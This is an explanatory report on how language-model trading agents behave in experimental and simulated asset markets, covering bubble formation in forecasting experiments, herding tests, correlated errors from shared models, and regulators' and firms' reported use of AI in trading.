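Cars Hommes and three colleagues designed this market for people and described it in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). Six participants each advise a pension fund, and all they do is forecast the price of a stock. The stock is the asset worth 60 from the earlier examples. A computer turns the average of the six forecasts into a price, using the same formula as in the fixed-rule simulations:

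p(t) = (average forecast of p(t+1) + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 200, the price is 203/1.05, or about 193. Almost any forecast the whole group shares is nearly right, because the price is only slightly closer to 60 than the forecast.

Participants know the average dividend and the interest rate, and they know that a higher forecast makes their fund buy more stock. They don't know the formula or the number of other forecasters, and they never see anyone else's forecasts. Like the fixed-rule programs, they forecast two periods beyond the latest price they have seen.

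Participants earn money only for accuracy. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, a forecast off by 1 earns 1,273, one off by 5 earns 637, and one off by 7 or more earns nothing. The market runs for 50 periods. The experimenters reject forecasts above 1,000, so the price can't go above about 955. Participants learn of the forecast limit only if they try to exceed it.

Five of the six human groups produced bubbles, and the price rose as high as fifteen times fundamental value. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019) report in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* that the price crashed once forecasts hit the limit and did not settle at 60 afterwards. People in the same group also ended up with similar trend-following strategies. They could not see one another's forecasts, so they must have converged by watching the same price.

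### Fifteen models in the same market

Saxena and colleagues ran each market with six copies of a single language model. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the research institute Ai2, and gave them the instructions written for human participants almost word for word. Each copy saw all the past prices but only its own two latest answers. The price formula has no random term and the market has no news, so only the forecasts can start a price movement.

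They defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row, and tested whether each bubble could be rational. In a rational bubble, the price's distance from 60 would grow by 5% per period. If the price goes from 100 to 104 and then to 109, for example, its distance from 60 grows from 40 to 44 and then to 49, or by 10% and then 11%, which is too fast for a rational bubble. They called a bubble speculative if growth was significantly above 5% between its start and the first slowdown.

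They also compared each copy's forecasts with the actual prices. A forecaster with correct expectations still makes errors, but these errors have no pattern, so one that regularly forecasts too low when the price is high counts as biased.

The table shows nine of the models and the human groups from 2008, with the overpricing converted into prices.

| Forecasters | Runs | Average price | Average peak price | Runs with a bubble | Bubbles that were speculative | Biased forecasters |
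|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 430 | 913 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 425 | 954 | 100% | 71% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 255 | 919 | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| People | 6 | 204 | 790 | 83% | 80% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 187 | 428 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| o3 | 6 | 145 | 810 | 100% | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 76 | 95 | 0% | – | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 60 | 66 | 0% | – | 81% |
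| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 61 | 61 | 0% | – | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 60 | 60 | 0% | – | 0% |

The 15 models fall into three groups. Five formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Seven formed no bubbles but still forecast badly, and at least 79% of their copies were biased. GPT-4o Mini, for example, kept the price about a quarter too high on average. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, held the price at or very close to 60.

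Only one of o3's six bubbles passed the test for speculation, but this does not show that the other five were rational. On average, o3's bubbles peaked after about eight periods. At 5% growth, a bubble would have had to start from a price of about 220 just to reach 300 in that time, and nothing in the market justified that starting price. The five more likely failed the test because it covers only the periods before the first slowdown, and a few uneven jumps seldom give a significant result.

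Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results in the size and frequency of its bubbles, but its bubbles peaked sooner and deflated more slowly. Its prices took about seven periods to peak and nine to fall by half, while prices in the human groups took about 16 periods to peak and only three to fall by half. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, examined three of the human groups and found that the growth rate increased as the price climbed, especially late in the bubble.

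### Why middling models formed bubbles

Saxena and colleagues attribute the differences to two traits: a model's capability and how strongly it extrapolates a trend. They measured capability as the model's average score on three tests, mostly of mathematics and science. To measure extrapolation, they gave every model the same six prices (53.65, 55.18, 57.52, 60.47, 63.49 and 67.47) and asked for the price two periods later. Repeating the last price gives a forecast of about 67. Adding the last rise twice gives about 75, and allowing for the rises getting larger gives a higher figure.

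The models that formed bubbles were moderately capable and extended the trend strongly. Less capable models tended to extend it only slightly. The most capable models generally divided 3 by 0.05 and forecast 60 in the market, regardless of how strongly they had extended the trend in the test. If six copies of a model all forecast 60, the price is 60 and they all get full marks, so they have no reason to change their forecasts. The justifications the models wrote before each forecast fit this account. In markets with bubbles, the copies rarely mentioned fundamental value and often fitted curves or growth rates to past prices.

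The trend-following rule from the fixed-rule simulations helps to explain why it matters so much how boldly forecasters extrapolate. A forecaster who adds the latest price change once has a g of 1, just below the threshold of 1.05, so a disturbance dies out. Extending a straight line two periods ahead means adding the change twice, so g is 2. If six such forecasters start at 60 and an error lifts the price to 61, the price passes 300 in period 9 and 900 in period 11.

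When g is between 1.05 and about 1.56, the price eventually turns by itself, as it did at 1.3. Above 1.56, it keeps rising until something outside the rule stops it. Language models use more than the latest change to make their forecasts, but many of their bubbles also seem to have ended because of an outside limit. OLMO-Think's average peak of 954 is almost exactly the highest price the limit on forecasts allows.

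The explanation based on middling capability is tentative, because it rests on 15 models, only five of which formed bubbles. GPT-4.1 is an awkward case because it often fitted curves to past prices but then toned down its forecasts, and it never formed a bubble.

Experiments on Qwen3-14B give firmer evidence about cause and effect because users can switch its step-by-step reasoning on and off. Bubbles formed only with the reasoning on. With it off, 90% of the copies were still biased, but they didn't extend trends strongly enough to inflate the price.

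Saxena and colleagues then left the reasoning off and prompted the model to look for accelerating trends, for example by fitting a quadratic or exponential curve. Bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs. They also told the model to take its time and think step by step, which may have restored some of the missing reasoning as well as encouraging bolder forecasts. Either way, the prompt's wording caused the bubbles, because nothing else had changed.

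### Six different models in one market

Traders in a real market would probably not all use the same model, so Saxena and colleagues also built a market from six different ones. In single-model markets, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles. R1-Llama and Gemma had formed none but made biased forecasts, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had stayed at or near 60. The researchers ran the mixed market 50 times with identical settings, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the models' answers.

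| Price path | Runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Little movement, usually close to 60 | 15 |
| Some swings but no bubble | 9 |
| Bubble, with the largest swings in the first half | 15 |
| Bubble, with the largest swings in the second half | 6 |
| Bubble, with large swings in both halves | 5 |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs. Six of these runs were fairly calm for the first 25 periods, so a long stretch of steady prices did not mean the market was stable.

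The two bubble-forming models could hardly have produced a bubble alone. If the other four had always forecast 60, trend followers would have made up a third of the market, and the threshold for g would have risen from 1.05 to 3.15. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash also cannot both have forecast 60 throughout every run, because two constant forecasts of 60 would have kept the price from rising much above 650, and it rose well past that. Whether a bubble forms probably depends on whether chance differences in the forecasts create a trend strong enough for the other models to start following it before it fades.

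Making the models' answers less random did not make the market predictable. Bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at the lowest randomness setting and in 7 of 17 at a middle setting. However, none of these runs had a bubble with large swings only in the second half.

Only one of the mixtures that Saxena and colleagues tested gave variable results, so mixing models may not always make a market unpredictable. When they combined five copies of Qwen3-14B with one other model, a bubble formed every time. Qwen3-32B gave variable results even when it was the only model in the market.

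### When forecasting 60 stops paying

When Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini was the only other model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Each model had been instructed to maximise its earnings, and by then forecasts of 60 were earning nothing.

Suppose the other five forecasters expect a price of 200. If the sixth also forecasts 200, the price is about 193. If the sixth forecasts 60, the price is still about 171, because one forecaster has only a sixth of the weight and cannot bring the price back to 60 alone. Forecasts that miss by 7 or more earn nothing, so a forecaster who sticks to 60 gets no reward while the price stays above 67, whereas following the trend offers at least some chance of one.

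All six would do better if they returned to 60 together, because each would then earn the full 1,300 points. But none of them can bring this about alone, and they cannot communicate.

The two models adapted differently. GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted from basing its forecasts on fundamental value to using a blend of value and trend, and then the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to write about how the other participants were probably forecasting, and based its own forecasts on that.

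| Sixth forecaster | Its average earnings per period | Average earnings of the Qwen3-14B copies | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned more than its competitors and amplified bubbles that would have formed without it, making them shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini earned less than the models around it and slowed the price swings. Its calming effect was limited, because the price took longer to fall from the peak as well as to reach it. A firm that chose between the two on earnings alone would pick the one that made the market more volatile.

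Both models earned well below 1,300 points per period, so neither came close to predicting the others perfectly. Their forecasts were poor even though switching to following the trend was a sensible response to the market.

### When higher forecasts lower the price

In some markets, expecting a high price leads to a low one. Farmers who expect lettuce to be expensive plant more of it, and the larger harvest pushes the price down. Economists call this negative feedback. To compare the two kinds of market, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through an experiment that Heemeijer and colleagues had run with people in 2009. Six forecasters predicted one period ahead, and one of two formulas set the price, apart from a small random term:

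Positive feedback: p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Negative feedback: p = (123 − average forecast) / 1.05

Both formulas give a price of 60 when everyone forecasts 60. If the average forecast is 70, the price with positive feedback is 69.5, so the shared mistake is nearly self-fulfilling. With negative feedback the price is 50.5, so the average forecast is immediately off by 19.5.

With positive feedback, people followed trends, adding an average of 0.67 of the latest price change to their forecasts, but with negative feedback they added none. GPT-4 behaved much the same way in both markets, while GPT-3.5 followed trends even more strongly than people when feedback was positive. With positive feedback, GPT-4's price settled slightly above 60, and GPT-3.5's went through large, slow swings. With negative feedback, both models' prices eventually reached 60. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods, compared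 with about ten for people and 25 for GPT-3.5.

The models therefore chase trends mainly where other forecasters' expectations make trends continue. GPT-4's results also depended on memory. It did not reach a steady price in either market when it was given all past prices but only its most recent piece of reasoning. Saxena and colleagues found no comparable effect when they varied the memory of three newer models.

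A crash can begin without any trigger, as one did in a GPT-3.5 market. The price had been rising for some time when, in period 39, one of the six copies of the model lowered its forecast by 2.5. The price stopped rising, the other copies gradually lowered their forecasts too, and the price fell until the end of the run. The first copy had written that it expected the upward trend to continue, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute its lower forecast to randomness in the model's output.

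Gemini-3-Flash's written justifications describe a strategy of predicting the other forecasters, and its higher earnings fit that description. These justifications also call for caution, because a model's stated reasons do not always match its forecast.

### Signs of leaked training data

The models' training data may have included descriptions of the 2008 experiment. Saxena and colleagues searched the models' justifications for words that would reveal this, such as the authors' names. They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from. GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini-3-Flash identified it. Gemini-2.5-Flash did not identify it but described its main finding. The smaller models' responses showed no sign that their training data included the experiment.

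None of the models guessed that the bubbles had approached 1,000. Most guesses were between 100 and 300. But Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which was not in its instructions, and this may have helped it beat the copies of Qwen3-14B.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that leaked knowledge of the experiment does not drive their main results. This is convincing for the bubbles that Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think formed, since neither model recognised the experiment. It is less convincing for the stable markets, because all three models that kept the price at 60 showed some knowledge of the experiment and may have been reproducing a textbook answer. Recognition alone cannot explain the stability, however, because o3 also recognised the experiment and formed a bubble in every run.

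### How much depends on the design

The pricing formula makes it easy for bubbles to form but does not force them. The Gemini models kept the price at 60 under the same formula. Its least realistic feature is that forecasters never run out of money. A pension fund in this market can keep buying at 900 if its adviser expects 950, and nobody loses money on a bad purchase. A forecaster that misses by 700 earns the same as one that misses by 7, and both stay in the market.

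The models that Henning and colleagues tested placed their own orders with limited cash, and they formed much smaller bubbles or none. The two sets of experiments used mostly different models, so the lack of budgets in the forecasting markets may not fully explain the difference. A model's record in one kind of market is also a poor guide to its behavior in the other. GPT-4o Mini was among the most bubble-prone models when it placed orders, but it formed no bubble when forecasts set the price.

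In most human markets and many of the language-model ones, the price began to fall only when forecasters hit the limit of 1,000, which they had not known about. These experiments are therefore better evidence that forecasters can start a bubble than that they can start a crash. The GPT-3.5 market is an exception, because its price began to fall without reaching any limit.

Experiments on people suggest that the unusually large influence each forecaster has in a market of six matters less than one might expect. Bao and colleagues ran the 2008 design with groups of 21 to 32 people, and six of seven markets formed large bubbles, faster than the small groups had. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2018), in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, compared groups of about 100 with groups of six and found no clear difference in prices. Some markets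 of each size were stable, and others had very large bubbles.

Five of the 13 small groups in the 2018 experiment were stable, compared with one of six in 2008. One possible reason is that, when the price was very high, some participants received messages saying the market was overvalued. Six groups are also too few to establish how often people form bubbles, so the human figure of 83% is only a rough benchmark.

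Several of the language-model results come from only a few runs. Saxena and colleagues ran each of the OpenAI and Gemini models by itself only six times. A model that formed bubbles in a fifth of its markets would have about a 26% chance of forming none in six. The small sample matters less for Gemini-3-Flash, which forecast exactly 60 every time, than for GPT-5 Mini, whose forecasts varied a little.

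Some evidence suggests that language models also extend trends in real stock prices. *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that models expected recent returns to continue, even though the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse, and that prompts did little to correct this. In *Generative Agents and Expectations* (Gusella and Vicario, 2025), a language model chose between trading on value and following the trend, using S&P 500 data from 1990 to 2020. Its choices were similar to those economists had estimated for investors in the same market. In both studies the models reacted to prices they had not influenced, so neither shows what happens when the models' own forecasts move the price.

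All 15 models in Saxena and colleagues' experiments are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and none came from Anthropic. Newer models may be more likely to calculate that the stock is worth 60, but Gemini-3-Flash could already do that and still chased the price once the other models in its market had started to.

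## Does using the same model or data make agents trade alike?

Agents that share a model or a data source trade alike when they receive the same information or make the same mistakes, and adding more agents does little to cancel out those mistakes. Herding is a different problem, in which traders copy one another's trades instead of acting on their own information. In experiments, language models have herded less than people, but they had separate information, so the results don't show how they behave when they share it.

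### How copying starts and stops

Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price is fixed at 50. Traders arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. They see earlier trades but not earlier signals, and an indifferent trader follows their own signal.

The first two traders get good signals and buy. The third gets a bad signal, which cancels out one of the good ones. With one good signal left, the third trader values the asset at 70 and also buys. This trader would have bought with either signal, so later traders learn nothing from the purchase, and the fourth trader is in the same position. From then on everyone buys, even if every later signal is bad. Economists call this an information cascade. The chance of two wrong signals in a row is 9% and the chance of two right ones is 49%, so about 16% of cascades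 go the wrong way (0.09/0.58), even though every trader makes the best available choice.

In 1998 Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed that a moving price prevents this. If a market maker raises the price to reflect what each purchase reveals, the price reaches 84 after two purchases. A trader with a bad signal still values the asset at 70, so they now sell. Because the price already reflects everything that past trades revealed, whether a trader values the asset above or below the price always depends on their own signal.

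Avery and Zemsky also found that herding returns if the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used a version of this model in which news arrives only 15% of the time. Otherwise the asset is worth 50 and people trade at random. The market maker suspects that most purchases are random, so two purchases raise the price only to 58. But a trader who has received a signal knows there is news and that the earlier buyers probably had signals too.

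| Price rule | Price after two purchases | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 50 | 70 | Buy |
| Market maker knows there is news | 84 | 70 | Sell |
| Market maker doubts there is news | 58 | 69 | Buy |

This herding is temporary because the price keeps rising while traders copy one another. If each purchase keeps raising the price at the same rate, it passes 69 after the fifth purchase, and the next trader with a bad signal sells.

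### Do language models copy one another?

In 2009 Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested Avery and Zemsky's theory on 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated the experiment separately with four language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results. In each round, the participants said what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one.

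| Decision | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, otherwise don't trade | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Don't trade whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
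| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

An earlier draft, Hansen and Lee (2025), used three of the four models. Those models followed their signals in 56–92% of decisions, and 0–5% of them were cascades.

When news was uncertain, copying the majority was the more profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, and they never did it, so Hansen and Lee are too generous in calling following the signal "rational". In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. That valuation would have been right for the first trader, but the earlier purchases had raised the value to 83. The models avoided herding largely because they failed to learn from others' trades. The same failure explains their cascades when news was certain, all of which went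 against the market, because a model that values the asset at no more than 70 will sell at any higher price, whatever its signal.

A firm that wants profits would try to correct this. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the uncertain market, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. In a simulation of 100 trading periods based on these decisions, the typical price reached the asset's true value faster than before. But prices in a few markets stayed far from that value because their cascades had started with wrong signals.

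In the experiment, each agent's signal had its own chance of being wrong, so agents that followed their signals helped the market average out the errors. The experiment did not test agents that receive the same signal. If twenty agents all act on one report that is right 70% of the time, they all trade in the wrong direction 30% of the time, even without copying each other.

Hansen and Lee came closer to testing a shared mistake in one variation, where they made red the good signal and green the bad one, reversing the usual convention. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. Since signals are right 70% of the time, informed traders in a market of only Claude 3.5 agents would have pushed the price the wrong way in about 70% of their trades.

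### Why adding agents barely helps

Suppose one agent manages $100 million, and its errors of judgement typically lead it to buy or sell $10 million too much. If many equal agents split the money and their errors are unrelated, one agent's excess buying tends to offset another's excess selling. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total error, relative to that of a single agent, is

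ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

where N is the number of agents. The second term shrinks as N grows. The first is the part of the error that all the agents share, and it stays however many there are. The table converts the variance back into the typical size of the mistaken order.

| Number of agents | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
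| 10 | $3.2 million | $4.4 million | $7.4 million |
| 100 | $1.0 million | $3.3 million | $7.1 million |
| 1,000 | $0.3 million | $3.2 million | $7.1 million |

If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5, the average of a thousand agents is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. Shared errors can start a price movement without any news about the asset. They can also amplify the price's reaction to real news if all the agents overreact in the same way.

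Agents at different firms can trade alike, as separate funds with similar methods did in August 2007. Using models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent either. Ross and colleagues measured how closely models' trades moved together when those trades were not correcting the price. By this measure, two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than two weaker models from the same company. If this holds outside their simulated market, this correlation could rise as models improve, even if no company gains market share.

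The problem can also arise within one firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and review one another's work. If they all run on the same language model, the system may amount to "a single hidden bet". The portfolio calculations would still differ, so the main danger is that the agents could all overlook the same flaw in their reviews.

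### AI-managed household portfolios

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage many households' savings. The agents follow fixed rules meant to imitate language models. They form views on 20 large American companies, choose a portfolio, check its risk and trade. The underlying share returns come from real data for 1990–2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

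The correlation between two agents' views in this model is

(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from a client's personal circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to every company's models, set at 0.48 based on Ross and colleagues' results. H is the chance that two random clients use the same company's model. One company had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. The correlation is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49, so millions of agents are equivalent to about two independent investors. If clients were spread evenly over a huge number of companies, H would approach zero, but the correlation could not fall below 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.29, which is equivalent to about 3.5 independent investors.

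Kohli also derives a multiplier for simultaneous selling. If a 1% fall in price triggers sales that lower it by a further κ%, and so on in the same proportion, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times the original one. That is twice the original fall when κ is 0.5 and five times when κ is 0.8. If κ were 1, the selling would never stop. The full simulation stays far from that point because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. Even when Kohli removed this diminishing effect and gave every agent an automatic risk rule, the estimated κ reached only 0.06. Most of the damage therefore comes from agents selling at the same time, and little comes from sales triggering further sales.

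The main measure is how much the agents lower the market over the worst 1% of five-day periods. This was 0.6% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. It did not increase when more clients used the same model. Agents mostly act on a view about a company by moving money from one share to another, so a shared view causes crowding in particular shares but little selling of the whole market. Automatic risk rules make agents sell across the whole market at once. Half of the simulated agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% of the agents halved their holdings after a loss of 15%.

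In replays of real crises, agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by another 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the final low slightly shallower because they had sold early and were already buying back. In both cases, they amplified a fall that something else had started.

Kohli then tested remedies on identical simulated markets.

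| Change | Effect on the agents' worst market falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | None |
| More personalised views | 3–6% larger |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Risk rules with different settings | 52% smaller |
| Limit on the agents' combined daily trading | 27–59% smaller |
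| Spread trades, varied settings and a moderate limit together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Among single remedies, varied settings worked best against rules triggered by volatility, because all the agents see the same volatility, and slower trading worked best against rules triggered by losses.

Using several providers did help when one of them failed. When an error made the dominant provider's model too pessimistic about the news, the market fell by 1.05%. The same error at one of ten equal providers caused a fall of 0.19%. When every provider's model had the error, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3%, however the clients were divided among providers.

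The finding that concentration does not worsen market-wide selling depends on what the models disagree about. In ordinary times, Kohli's agents have views about individual companies. Real language models could also share a view of the whole market, for instance that AI companies are overpriced and their fall will soon pull down other stocks. A dominant model would then have a much larger effect on market-wide selling. Kohli also leaves out traders who might buy from the agents at a discount or sell ahead of them. Nobody has enough data on real AI-managed portfolios to check the results.

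### Faster runs

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their model, investors either run, by selling or withdrawing their money, or stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the system's resilience. Staying costs c, whether or not there is a crisis, and pays b only if there is none. If everyone can get out equally easily, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below c/b.

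AI gives investors more precise information. This leaves the threshold unchanged but makes behaviour all-or-nothing, because investors now agree on which side of it they are. AI systems also rely on similar data. If this common information is precise enough compared with what each investor knows privately, the same conditions can lead to either calm or a run, depending on what investors expect of one another.

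The third change is speed. Suppose people who try to run succeed with probability p, while AI agents always succeed. If AI agents are a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes

(c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

When c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 if all investors are human and 0.40 if half are AI agents. A system that could survive the loss of 35% of its investors would be safe if they were all human but would collapse if half were AI agents.

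Danielsson and Uthemann expect calmer markets on ordinary days but worse extremes, with crises that used to take days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours. They also think AI may be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in the training data. Their case is theoretical, and their calculation about speed unrealistically assumes that every AI agent can sell in time, even if they all sell at once. In a real market somebody has to buy what they sell, so speed is less of an advantage when everyone else is fast too. In the fund-withdrawal experiment described earlier, the language models withdrew gradually, while the simpler learning programs tended to withdraw together.

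### Why a monoculture may be hard to leave

Career pressure may keep firms using the same model even if they notice that sharing it is dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models fund managers who risk dismissal if they depart from the usual approach and do badly. Each therefore has more reason to adopt AI when others have done so. As this pressure increases, adoption rises slowly until it reaches a tipping point, then jumps to near-universal use.

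Meanwhile, managers who rely on AI get worse at judging investments themselves. If the variance of their errors grows by 5% a year, it is 63% larger after ten years. This makes returning to human judgement less attractive, so reducing the pressure to its old level no longer reverses the shift to AI.

The danger in this model requires prices to affect the real economy. A company whose share price falls may have to pay more to borrow, which lowers its true value and seems to confirm the pessimistic forecast. Without this feedback, shared errors make prices more volatile but do not multiply losses. There is no trap without shared errors, and firms can leave as easily as they entered if no skill is lost. Meng and Chen estimate that all three together would make extreme losses 18–54% larger.

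Their evidence that funds are becoming more alike comes from American institutions' quarterly reports of their shareholdings. The average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% in 2013–2016 to 52% between late 2016 and 2022. This fits their theory, but a few technology companies also came to dominate the American market in those years, which would have increased the overlap even without AI. Most of this period was also before ChatGPT's release. The estimate of 18–54% is best read as an illustration, because one of its inputs is an AI adoption rate of about 70%, which they inferred from these same trends.

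### What central banks are testing

In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026), a senior Bank of England official, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis.

The Bank is studying this with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) has language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know which features of an agent's design make decisions more correlated, and whether stress strengthens the effect. The BIS described the project as under way in June, and it does not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

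### When does mixing models help?

Mixing models makes simultaneous trades less likely, but a price can become unstable without everyone trading alike. When Saxena and colleagues mixed six models, bubbles formed in about half of the runs.

Suppose some agents use a model that always forecasts the fundamental value of 60, and the rest use a model that adds twice the latest price change to its forecast, so that g is 2. In the fixed-rule market described earlier, the price is unstable when the trend followers' share multiplied by g exceeds 1.05. The market is therefore stable if every agent uses the first model and explosive if every agent uses the second. With equal numbers of each, the product is 1.0 and disturbances die out. If two-thirds of the agents use the second model, the product is 1.33 and disturbances grow. Diversity therefore stabilizes a market of trend followers if it brings in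 enough value traders, but it can destabilize a market that was calm because every agent used the first model.

The value traders also have to keep trading on value, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stopped doing so once forecasts of 60 no longer made money. An agent that keeps trading on value after several losing periods preserves diversity better than one that merely comes from another company.

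A regulator rarely knows in advance whether a popular model is a good one. In the market with uncertain news, Claude 3.5 followed its signals in every decision when the colours were neutral. When red meant good and green meant bad, all the copies failed together. Mixing models is a sensible precaution against this if the other models don't have the same flaw. It protects much less when the agents share an automatic rule for selling after a price fall, because they will then sell together regardless of their models' assessments of the price.

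## How do AI agents differ from earlier human and automated traders?

A language-model agent is slower than a high-frequency program and faster than most people. It can read news and social media in addition to prices, it takes its strategy from plain-language instructions, and it usually runs on one of a few companies' models. These differences weaken some causes of earlier crashes and strengthen others. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, because professional firms seem not to let these agents trade directly and retail customers began using them only recently.

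### What trading firms use AI for

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, asked its members how they use AI in trading. Its report, *AI in Trading* (2026), says that AI mostly supplies larger trading systems with forecasts of prices, volume or liquidity. Some systems also use AI to choose which exchange to send an order to. FMSB found no trading system that ran without human supervision, and knew of no firm that let generative AI, such as language models, trade directly.

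One of its case studies describes a currency dealer that uses language models to turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into a signal. Other models combine this signal with prices and the dealer's own positions, and reinforcement learning then helps place orders and adjust the prices clients see. The language models are too slow to trade directly, so their output passes through several steps before it affects an order. Separate controls that do not use AI check the size and price of each order before it goes out.

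Breeden cited this review when she said in June 2026 that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work, so her statement is not independent evidence.

In *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, lists 836 uses of AI that firms reported in the third quarter of 2025. Ten were for algorithmic trading and three were for high-frequency trading. Agents made up 17% of the uses, and 5% of all uses ran with high autonomy. The number of uses is a poor guide to trading volume, since one algorithm at a large firm can trade more than hundreds of small firms do. Over 40% of the responses came from Portugal and Malta, and only eight of 728 came from the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's largest high-frequency firms.

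Later reports agree that financial firms use AI mostly behind the scenes. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the five most common uses are back-office functions. Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, found that bond firms were experimenting with AI but made little live use of it in trading, though he suspects that firms are building more than they admit on conference panels. In November, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in saying this, while firms that want to look modern have an interest in overstating their use of AI. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption because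 the term has no clear definition.

### Agents for retail customers

Retail customers have gone further than the banks. In May 2026 Robinhood, an American brokerage with about 29 million customers, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. According to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers, or about 0.5% of the total, had opened accounts for this by late September. The company then announced in-app agents that customers can instruct in plain English. eToro, Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

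Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, writes that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own figure is for uses of its tools, which also provide market and portfolio data. That is about 200 uses per account per day, most of which are probably not trades.

Each agent can use only the money in a separate account, and customers approve every trade unless they turn that setting off. An agent that needs approval can't trade faster than the customer approves its trades. A planned feature, "Loops", would change this by letting an agent repeat a strategy around the clock, for instance by checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold.

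### Live trading contests

In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the contest was meant to test whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. All six models received the same prompts, and the first season lasted just over two weeks.

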